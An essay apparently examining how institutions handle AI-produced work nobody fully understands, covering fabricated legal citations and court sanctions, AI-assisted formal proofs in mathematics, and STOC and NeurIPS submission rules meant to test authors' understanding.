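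Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI, not to the penalties. Henderson reports that Charlotin also thinks people have become more aware of the problem, and publicity about sanctions may have contributed to that. The new rules in New York and Florida can't explain the start of the decline, because they took effect only in June. Court decisions also lag behind the filings they discuss. In the New York trademark case, about eight months passed between the first bad brief and the judgment.

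These counts should also be compared with the total number of cases. America's federal trial courts alone receive hundreds of thousands of new cases a year, so judges find fake citations in well under 1% of cases. Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem, but his database includes only errors that a court discussed, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has reached 100 only by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. To measure the true rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings.

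The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. They found only 4,046 fabricated references, or about one in 24,000, but the rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 per 10,000 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), which used a different method and included papers not yet peer reviewed, estimates that authors cited nearly 147,000 nonexistent works in 2025 alone.

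When Topaz and colleagues checked, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the papers with fake citations. Courts probably catch more fake citations than journals do because each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Ray describes a prestigious Wall Street firm that had to apologise to a judge after its opponents listed about three dozen errors. Journal reviewers, by contrast, are usually unpaid and gain nothing by looking up every reference.

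The likelihood of a penalty matters as much as its size. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to check a brief and could earn $900 in that time. A $5,000 fine makes checking worthwhile only if skipping the check would lead to a fine more than 18% of the time. If the AI invents a case in only one brief in 100, the expected fine is at most $50. Lawyers also worry about their reputations and licences, so the real deterrent is stronger. But it still gets weaker as AI improves, unless courts raise the penalties.

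Penalties don't stop everyone who receives them. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a lawyer who let other people use his account to file documents he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. The court imposed a financial penalty on him and his client, referred him for discipline and restricted further motions. The client's side then filed a flurry of motions, nearly all of which showed signs of AI fabrication. Such people are unusual and get attention because they keep offending, so we can learn little from them about the many lawyers who may have become more careful.

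Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be a better test. Both groups can use the same AI, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If professional penalties work, fake citations should have fallen faster among lawyers. An analysis described in Legal Reader found that people representing themselves accounted for 60% of the American cases, but that figure doesn't show which group is improving or how many documents each group filed.

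### Errors that are harder to see

A fake citation is unusually easy to prove, because you only have to check whether the case exists. In the same analysis, 53% of 3,609 errors were invented cases, 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. The true share of wrong descriptions is probably higher, since finding one requires reading the case and understanding the argument.

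Better AI will change this mix. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a test of 20 models, reported by the journal Nature, in which the new ones almost never cited nonexistent sources. Tay, a university librarian, says the remaining errors are subtler and include citing real papers for claims they don't support. Hicks warns that AI can also produce legal arguments that quietly hurt the client. A lawyer could verify every citation in a brief containing such an argument, sign it honestly and still lose a case that a better argument would have won, and a court would be unlikely to sanction anyone for that.

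This makes penalties less effective at keeping people thinking about their work. A lawyer can avoid almost every recent sanction by running the brief through a program that looks up citations. That's worth doing, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for it. But confirming that every cited case exists doesn't help the lawyer understand the argument, and a clean report may give them a reason not to read further.

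### What a signature can't supply

A rule can require a reviewer to check an AI's work, but it doesn't give her the time or the knowledge to do it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles even with pay and instant feedback, and most real work is harder to check than those puzzles. For example, someone who can't afford a lawyer may be able to confirm that a case cited by an AI exists, but not be able to tell whether it helps them.

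Medsker and Virmani argue that companies often use human approval to shield themselves from liability. They say a person can oversee an AI agent properly only if she knows what it proposes to do and why, has time to consider it, and can stop it through the system itself rather than just having formal authority to do so. They think most current arrangements provide none of this. They don't measure how common the problem is, but their conditions are a sensible test of whether a signature reflects real oversight.

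European law tries to provide some of what a signature lacks. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements would probably not apply to the payments company, because ordinary payment code would probably not count as high-risk.

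The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Medsker and Virmani report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027–2028. The new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law that would have helped people sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. Victims can still use national law, and new EU rules on defective products cover software from 9 December 2026. Those rules deal with injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help customers whom a company had charged twice.

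### Choosing tasks and tools with care

Defenders of strict responsibility can reply that it affects what people decide to give to AI in the first place. A lawyer who knows she must answer for every line can refuse to file a brief she doesn't understand, ask for a shorter one, or use AI only to search for cases that she will then read. The rule can help even without giving her more time, as long as it leads her to take on less.

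Many of the developers in Choudhuri and colleagues' study said they gave AI tasks whose results they could verify and kept the important decisions for themselves. Almost all of them (99%) wanted AI to back its claims with evidence, and 92% wanted it to deliver work in self-contained pieces that a person can review. The researchers did much the same in their own analysis. Two of them reviewed every category against the answers it came from before three AI models sorted 726 written answers into those categories. The two researchers then sorted about a tenth of the answers themselves and mostly agreed with the AI.

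This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that strict responsibility caused the care. Developers may have learned that small changes are easier to fix. Strict rules could also lead people to hide their use of AI or avoid it where it would help. Choosing a specialised tool is only a partial safeguard. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools designed to draw on real documents still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, though newer versions have probably improved.

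The reply works best for people who control their own workload. A professor can wait another month before posting a paper, and a law firm partner can turn down a client. An engineer whose manager expects 40 approvals a day can't choose smaller tasks without risking her job. Strict responsibility is supposed to improve the choice of how much work to take on, but her manager makes that choice. The company should therefore have him sign too, to confirm that she had enough time to read what she approved.

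## Does it matter if AI's work is correct but nobody understands it?

If a computer could guarantee that new payment code would never charge anyone twice, neither the engineer nor her manager would need to read the code to protect customers from that error. Mathematics now has something close to this guarantee, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians who still want to understand the proof must therefore want more than protection from errors.

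### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof includes every step, even those an ordinary proof leaves for an expert to fill in. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the language, checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from a few basic assumptions, or axioms. The check is the same whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to appear in more than one version.

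A person still has to check that the statement at the top of the file matches what mathematicians mean, which is easy to get wrong. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about where the zeta function equals zero. For some numbers s, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, but for others the sum never settles on a value, and mathematicians define the function by other means. Suppose a careless author defined it in Lean by the sum alone. Lean gives every expression a value, and it gives 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't settle. The function would then be zero wherever the sum doesn't settle, and Lean would accept a short "disproof" of the hypothesis that had nothing to do with the real problem.

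People do make mistakes of this kind. In the Lean community's chat archive, someone who had posted a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis admits they hadn't fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on where a function applies.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, and a formula of Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it limits the error in such predictions. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the error for the primes up to x would then be less than √x · log x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upward. At one million, the limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129.

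On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. It consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after running several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded in a public log of the checks that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

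The formal statement was also unusually trustworthy. People had already written it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. They had used the same functions to prove an established theorem about primes, which would probably have exposed a badly wrong definition. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). A newer problem may not have an existing statement, and if an AI writes both the statement and the proof, someone has to read the statement very carefully.

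Alpöge admitted that his code was full of garbage, and others soon shortened it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions a version with 300,000 lines and another with 76,000, which appeared within the week. The 76,000-line version is less than half a percent of the original length, but still far longer than most people would want to read.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that no human understood the proof yet. That is true of the whole proof, but Alpöge understood the plan. In the note, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, which counts how many times over a function is zero at a point. Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole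 numbers, where it would correspond to something like differentiating them. The new proof gets a similar effect by chaining many transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge steered the work towards a toy version of the problem, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be.

He was less sure of the rest. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, a footnote says that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense." In a comprehension audit like the one Bodkin and colleagues propose for engineers, he could have explained the approach but few of the details.

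Hours after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a rival proof, about 900 pages long, that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that experts are still working through it, and Masullo himself says it is far from ready. His draft may be wrong, but he can at least explain what he was trying to do on each page.

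### Hundreds of results at once

The Riemann proof got the attention of the best number theorists in the world, but most AI results won't. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

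Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that someone noticed within a day. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). If an expert needed a week to check each of the roughly 400 others, the job would take one person about eight years.

Formal proof can remove most of this work, because a kernel catches errors like a wrong sign in the middle of an argument. But it doesn't help anyone decide which of the 722 manuscripts contain an idea worth learning. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that somebody has to find, connect and explain the useful results, and that this won't happen unless people get time and recognition for it. He adds that five years ago there was already far too much new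 mathematics for one person to absorb.

### Theorems as a sign of understanding

In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

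Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the central claim, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Until recently, hardly anyone could solve a famous problem without finding ideas that others could learn, so a solution was good evidence of progress. AI has weakened this connection. If companies and universities keep rewarding solutions, they may get many more solutions without the understanding that made them valuable. The medallists fear that mass-producing answers could even do harm by using up problems that would have led people to new ideas.

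This view is much older than the current dispute. In 1994, William Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by meeting a "production quota" of theorems. The signatories also don't all dislike AI. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Terence Tao, one of the best-known signatories, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier.

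The Navier–Stokes proof supports their case. Mathematicians believed it was correct, but James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from its 166 pages had been very difficult (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had hoped that insight into the equations would lead to better models of turbulence and the lift on aircraft wings. Engineers already use the equations every day, so they gain little from knowing only that the equations can break down in some extreme case.

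But the verdict came within two weeks of the announcement. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of another famous problem, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003, and other experts took about three years to work through it. It would have been unfair to complain in the first month that they had learned nothing. The claim that AI is using up good problems is also a prediction, and it will take years to test.

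Idrissi points out that knowing something is true also has value of its own. Anyone can now use Schoenfeld's bound on the primes, and hundreds of other results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, without reading the proof. One of them is Gary Miller's 1976 test, which quickly determines whether a number is prime. Its guarantee depended on a generalized form of the hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude also proved. The practical gain is modest, because another fast test has had a full guarantee since 2002. Still, mathematicians got all of these results at once without having to understand anything new.

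In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages by many people, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks a "village of mathematicians" may come to understand AI proofs in the same way. The comparison only partly holds, because at least one person understood each part of the classification well enough to write it down, while nobody may yet have understood parts of the Riemann proof that well.

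### Openness and credit

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany and colleagues, deals mainly with questions that a proof checker can't settle, such as who deserves credit for a proof. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to try to find and credit the work that a model drew on, and to say so when they can't. Under the declaration, people remain solely responsible for the correctness and citations of what they publish. It also suggests that organizations might require a human description of the central arguments in AI-assisted work.

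The Riemann proof meets some of these standards very well. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check it, which was never true of a difficult proof on paper. But Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't repeat the discovery, and he released the result before he could explain it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called this "frankly completely outrageous." Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him. Calegari said Alpöge had found the proof as one might find a book in a library of every possible book, and hadn't claimed to have written it in the traditional sense.

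Calegari's defence is reasonable on the question of honesty, since Alpöge said plainly what he didn't know. But taking responsibility for a proof can mean vouching that it is correct or being able to answer questions about it. Thanks to Lean, Alpöge can do the first with more confidence than almost any mathematician before him, but he can't yet do the second for much of the proof.

The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows why rules about credit still matter. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem together. As Torres (2026) recounts in *No. 025*, Buckmaster says an OpenAI researcher proposed he write up the result as its only author, leaving out Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. Torres also cites the mathematician Olga Holtz, who argues that a check in Lean can't show whether people made a discovery fairly. If researchers expect a company with thousands of AI agents to overtake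 them as soon as they mention a promising idea, they'll stop mentioning ideas, and everyone will understand less.

### Results as public goods

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks many of his colleagues confuse the purpose of mathematics with their own enjoyment of it. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in a few weeks but decline because they care more about the understanding they gain from running experiments. The public would be appalled. Juhász argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public, mathematicians need a good reason to keep AI away from them, and if the problems don't matter, it is hard to see why the public should pay anyone to work on them.

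This is a strong argument against reserving certain problems for people, which is how Juhász uses it. It is less effective against the medallists, who accept that AI could be a great benefit and ask for solutions that people can understand. The comparison with cancer is also incomplete, because a cure helps patients even if no doctor knows how it works, while a theorem in pure mathematics often helps people only when its ideas turn out to be useful elsewhere. Juhász seems to allow for this, since he defends AI that produces "a checkable, human-readable proof." The Riemann proof was checkable from the start, but it wasn't human-readable.

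### Digesting a result afterwards

One answer to the medallists is that understanding can come later. The best example so far is the Jacobian conjecture, a notorious problem in algebra. It concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map is reversible near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output.

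On July 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable:

F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can confirm this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also reports a check in Isabelle, a proof checker separate from Lean.

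The formula doesn't show why it works. For the determinant to be constant, more than a thousand terms have to cancel, which seems very unlikely. The next day, Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gave a much better explanation, building on what others had worked out.

His explanation starts with multiplication. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic, such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). Any of the three factors could have been the linear one, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if you know that the linear factor was close to t − 1, you can work out the exact pair (once you have fixed a scale for the two expressions). So multiplication is reversible near each input but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

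Tao then had to find inputs that form ordinary three-dimensional space. One choice works, and it gives essentially the same map the AI had found. He could prove this by calculation, but he writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

This is full understanding, because someone who has followed the argument can try the same trick on other problems. Understanding also comes in degrees. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used simple properties of the formula to explain which terms appear in it, but they could not explain the numbers in front of those terms.

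The Jacobian counterexample was easy to understand, though, since it fits on a line or two. The four-colour theorem is a less encouraging precedent. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, but they needed a computer to check well over a thousand cases. A simpler proof in 1997 cut this to 633 cases, but a computer still had to check them. Some true statements may have no short explanation. The Riemann proof seems to fall between these examples. It became far shorter within days, Rubinstein has drafted an exposition of its methods, and Alpöge expects someone to find a much simpler proof.

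### Should people still judge and explain?

Even if AI finds all the proofs, people might still have the work of judging what is true. It makes little sense for them to check the individual steps of a formal proof, because a person is much more likely to miss an error than the kernel is. But someone has to decide whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the result is important, and whether to trust an argument that nobody has formalized. Idrissi would keep checking AI's arguments even if AI made fewer mistakes than people do, because a system may change after an update or do worse on a new subject, and nobody would know without regular checks.

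The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, also relies on human judgment. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute considers awarding the prize only after a proof has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The delay has some use even for a proof that computers certified in a day, because mathematicians will have to study the proof before they can say what its ideas are worth.

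People could also specialize in explaining AI's results, as Tao did with the Jacobian counterexample. Idrissi finds that current models explain mathematics badly, spending several paragraphs on elementary details and mentioning the key point only in passing. But this role for people may not last either. A chatbot helped Tao with his explanation, and Juhász suspects that AI may soon be good at building theories too.

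The medallists complain that people can't learn from the proofs, so they should be pleased if AI becomes good at explaining. But an explanation teaches someone only if they work through it. The experiments with students and programmers showed that people can read a fluent answer, feel they understand it and do badly on the next problem. Even if AI wrote all the mathematics textbooks, people would still have to decide whether to study them.

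### What a lack of understanding costs

The practical harm depends on what people would have done with the understanding. Missed applications are probably the greatest harm. Nobody can search a proof for ideas about turbulence if they can't understand its ideas. This harm is hard to measure because we can't list discoveries that nobody has made.

Wrong formal statements are a more immediate danger. A company might rely on a theorem about the security of its encryption, then discover that the formal version included a false assumption about how its computers work. The encryption would be broken even though the proof was valid. To prevent this, someone must understand the statement and the machines, but not necessarily the proof.

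A third harm would develop slowly. The medallists warn of a break in the "transmission chain" between mathematicians, through which each generation learns methods by working on problems with the previous one. If students see no point in struggling with problems that AI can solve in an afternoon, fewer of them will become able to extend or question what it produces. AI might extend its own results, as Claude did when it went beyond the original hypothesis to the generalized version before Alpöge announced anything. But then people would depend on whichever companies own the best models for answers and, increasingly, for the choice of which questions to ask.

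These costs seem real, though for now they look more like a delay than a permanent loss. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, they would justify slowing down to write up the proof properly, but not wishing the problem were still open.

### Why medicine and software are different

Formal proofs can also verify software, and Microsoft first developed Lean for this purpose. *Breaking the Cycle of Uncertainty* (De Moura, 2025) argues that such proofs can replace the manual review and partial testing that most software still depends on. The payments company could ask an AI to prove that its code never charges a customer twice for the same order. Unlike a test, the proof would cover every possible order.

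But someone would have to define "the same order." A customer might deliberately buy two identical tickets a minute apart, or a bank might take the money and then report that the payment had failed. The proof would also assume that the bank's system works as documented. Mathematicians knew very well what the Riemann hypothesis meant, because they had discussed it for more than 160 years before it needed a formal statement, but few companies can describe what they want from their software nearly as clearly.

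With a formal proof, the engineer could skip the 4,000 lines that the AI wrote and read a specification, a page or two stating exactly what the code does. She would need to know a lot about payments, banks and customers, but less about programming. Reading the specification would be a much better use of ten minutes than skimming the code, but she could still approve the wrong specification.

A mathematician who doesn't understand a proof misses out on its ideas, but Lean's kernel can still check it, and a true theorem stays true. Medicine has no equivalent of the kernel. If an AI proposes a drug and nobody knows why it works, the best available check is a clinical trial, which shows how the drug affected a limited number of people over a limited time. A drug that was safe in the trial may still harm patients who are older or who take other medicines. Knowing how the drug works is one of the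 few ways to predict such harm before it happens. Without that knowledge, a doctor may not know which patients shouldn't take the drug.

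## Can institutions make people show that they understand what they submit?

A paper with a good theorem used to be evidence that its authors understood the subject. Now that an AI can write the paper, conferences and universities that want evidence of understanding have to ask for it separately.

Many institutions have started with disclosure, in which authors state what they used AI for. Readers then know how a paper was produced, but not whether any of its authors could explain it. An author could disclose every use of AI without understanding the paper, or thoroughly understand a proof while hiding that AI helped with it. Showing understanding takes a demonstration, such as a talk or an answer to an unexpected question.

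### What worried the STOC committee

STOC, the annual Symposium on Theory of Computing, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and it is now running an ambitious test of whether people can be made to show that they understand what they submit. Its next meeting is in June 2027. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 99 researchers who choose the papers write that the conference exists to select the best work and give people a place to learn about it. AI makes both harder, because people can now make progress on an important problem without understanding it, its field or why anyone cares about it.

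The committee expected many more papers. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years, but submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50% and 66%. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. The committee also expected more mediocre papers, since researchers who know STOC's standards usually hold back their weaker work and newcomers using chatbots may not. It also feared that some speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

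William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had already seen some of this as a reviewer for SODA. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) reports that at least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were easy to spot. The rest were harder, and one of them got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the later proofs, which had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether a machine-written paper could get past the reviewers, and planned to train their system on the reviews.

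### Five rules

STOC's committee debated many policies and voted for five, which it calls experiments.

| Rule | The committee's main reasons |
|---|---|
| Each author may appear on at most five papers | Keeps the number low enough for proper discussion |
| Reviewers can see the authors' names | Authors should stand behind their work, and it is easier to find reviewers without a conflict of interest |
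| Every submission is public | Discourages unfinished drafts, and lets reviewers use AI without leaking confidential work |
| An author must explain the paper in a video | Checks that the authors understand the result and can present it |
| Everyone may use AI and should disclose how | AI can help with research, writing and checking, while people keep making the judgments |

The cap stops one person from flooding the conference with papers, but not a thousand people who submit one or two each. It works best with a rule in STOC's call for papers that every author must be human. With both rules, a company testing a paper generator, like the group Kretschmer came across, would need another person willing to be listed as an author for every five papers.

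When reviewers can see authors' names, anyone with a reputation in the field risks it by submitting a bad paper, though an outsider has little to lose. Reviewers may also go easier on a famous author than on a student they have never heard of, which anonymity helps prevent.

To make submissions public, the call for papers told authors to post each one on arXiv before the deadline. arXiv limits authors to two submissions a month, so anyone with five papers would have had to start early. According to the later explanation, the organisers post the papers themselves.

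The committee guessed that it would get 1,200 to 1,600 submissions with these rules announced, and perhaps many more if it did nothing. In early November, STOC's public list held 1,665, slightly above that range and about twice the usual number. So the rules didn't prevent a large increase, but they may have made it smaller. The count can't show whether they did. STOC's submissions grew faster than SODA's or ITCS's, but that may be because its deadline came later in a year when AI was improving quickly. Authors then had until November 16 to send their videos, so fewer papers may be under review.

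### A talk that can only hurt

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video explaining why the problem matters, what is new, the ideas behind the proofs and the hardest steps. At least one author must give the talk and be visible on screen. AI may help with slides and editing but can't present. A plain Zoom recording is enough, because reviewers are supposed to ignore production quality. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

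It is less clear how much the video counts. The committee calls the paper "the main artifact being evaluated" in its explanation of the rules, but its video instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The two statements are compatible if a bad video can get a strong paper rejected but a good one can't make up for a weak paper, since every claim and proof has to be in the written version. That policy is defensible for a conference where authors have to speak. But reviewers don't have to watch the videos, so a poor talk will hurt only authors whose reviewers do.

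The committee expects reviewers to watch the video especially when they suspect that AI wrote a paper its authors don't understand. Since reviewers can see the authors' names, they may suspect an unknown author from an unfamiliar university sooner than a well-known professor whose paper is just as hard to follow. Reviewers also have to distinguish poor understanding from poor performance, since someone who is nervous on camera or speaks English as a third language can sound unsure of a proof they spent two years on.

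Some of the details soften this. Authors can record the talk as often as they like, unlike students in an oral examination, and they can email the committee's chair to ask for an exemption. A team can also choose its most fluent speaker, although a nervous person who works alone can't. Because only one author has to speak, the video is evidence only about that author, and the others may not understand any of the paper.

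The committee understandably made watching the videos optional, because reviewers don't have the time. If one member watched each of the 1,665 videos, at 25 minutes apiece, it would take about 690 hours in total, or seven hours per member. If three reviewers watched each one, it would take 21 hours per member, in addition to the roughly 50 papers each member has to read or pass to outside reviewers.

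### Coached by AI

An author who doesn't understand their own paper can ask an AI to script a 25-minute recorded talk and then read it out. Sánchez reports in *How AI has turned job hunting into a Kafkaesque experience* that some job applicants already do something similar in live interviews, using software that listens to the questions and shows answers on the screen. A recorded talk is easier to fake than an interview because nobody interrupts it.

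Coaching isn't always cheating, though. If an author has an AI explain the proof and test her with hard questions until she can answer them, she has learned the paper, which is what the committee wanted. The easiest way to pass a good enough test of understanding is to understand the work. That gives such tests a big advantage over disclosure rules, which may be easiest to pass by leaving something out.

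The test is good enough only if it includes questions the author hasn't prepared for, such as which step fails if one assumption is dropped. STOC could add them without much extra work by waiting until it knows which papers it wants to accept. If it planned to accept 250, a ten-minute call with an author of each would take about 42 hours, or less than half an hour per committee member. Authors could still use prompting software on a video call, and the calls wouldn't reduce the number of submissions. But they would test understanding better than recordings, and the committee would need far fewer of them.

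### What disclosure is good for

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), STOC's parent organisation, no longer requires authors to disclose that AI helped them write a paper. They must still disclose its use in the research, such as in coding or analysis, and they remain responsible for everything, as *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* explains. But STOC exempts only minor copy-editing from disclosure, and it suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI, even if only to say that the authors used none.

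The blog post about ACM's rule argues for dropping special disclosure of AI. A statement like "we used ChatGPT to improve the writing" doesn't reveal whether the chatbot fixed typos or invented a reference, and it will soon be as uninformative as saying that the authors used a spreadsheet. The post instead proposes detailed logs of prompts, code changes, failed runs and discarded results, which would help another researcher trace where a result came from. But nobody has time to read a complete log of 30 agents working for a week, and such a log can't show that the authors understood what the agents did.

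The post itself ends with a disclosure that an AI wrote most of it, that the whole job took about an hour, and that the human author takes full responsibility. Readers know whom to ask about its claims, but they can't tell from the disclosure how well he could defend each one.

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to respond to vague disclosures of AI use by demanding detailed ones. SODA already had a disclosure rule, but it was so loose that people who broke it were rarely penalized, and few honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. In his own essay's disclosure, Kretschmer names the model he used, lists the jobs he gave it (such as finding and checking facts) and says that he wrote all the text himself. Readers who know this can check the facts more carefully, and writing the disclosure takes the author a few minutes.

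If reviewers think less of papers that used AI, authors who honestly report using it are at a further disadvantage to those who hide it. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, tries to reduce this disadvantage by having papers compete only against others that used AI to a similar degree. He describes four classes of paper: those that used no AI, those where AI contributed no more than someone the authors would thank in the acknowledgements, those where it contributed as much as a co-author, and those where it did most of the work.

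Authors in the last class would also have to declare that they understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions. The conference would find out whether they do only after accepting the paper. If people admire papers in the "no AI" track most, some authors will also falsely claim that they used no AI, and reviewers will have no good way to prove otherwise.

### Who wrote the words?

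NeurIPS, a major AI conference, has a section for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, the section's chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. They checked the submissions with Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. They rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of the total, without review and normally without appeal. For another 123, they asked for evidence that people had done the substantial work (NeurIPS, 2026).

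The chairs accept that someone could use AI responsibly by checking every line and using it only to rephrase their own ideas. But they object that reviewers can't tell such a paper from a careless one, and so end up doing the checking themselves. They put the burden of proof on the authors, who could appeal by sharing a version history that showed the paper before any AI edits, just after the largest AI edits, and in its final form. The authors also had to include an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

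This checks who wrote the text, which is better evidence of understanding in a position paper than in mathematics. Writing an argument is a large part of working it out, while the person who types up a proof may have done none of the thinking. Even so, someone could pass by paraphrasing an AI's argument by hand, and they might not learn much from doing so. In Shen and Tamkin's study, retyping the AI's code taught programmers no more than pasting it did. An author could also fake the version history, as a student can fake early drafts.

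The detection program can check a thousand papers in an afternoon. The chairs used it cautiously. They ran it on passages of about 100 words, so three of ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored below the level for automatic rejection. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT was released, came close to that level, so false alarms about human writing are probably rare.

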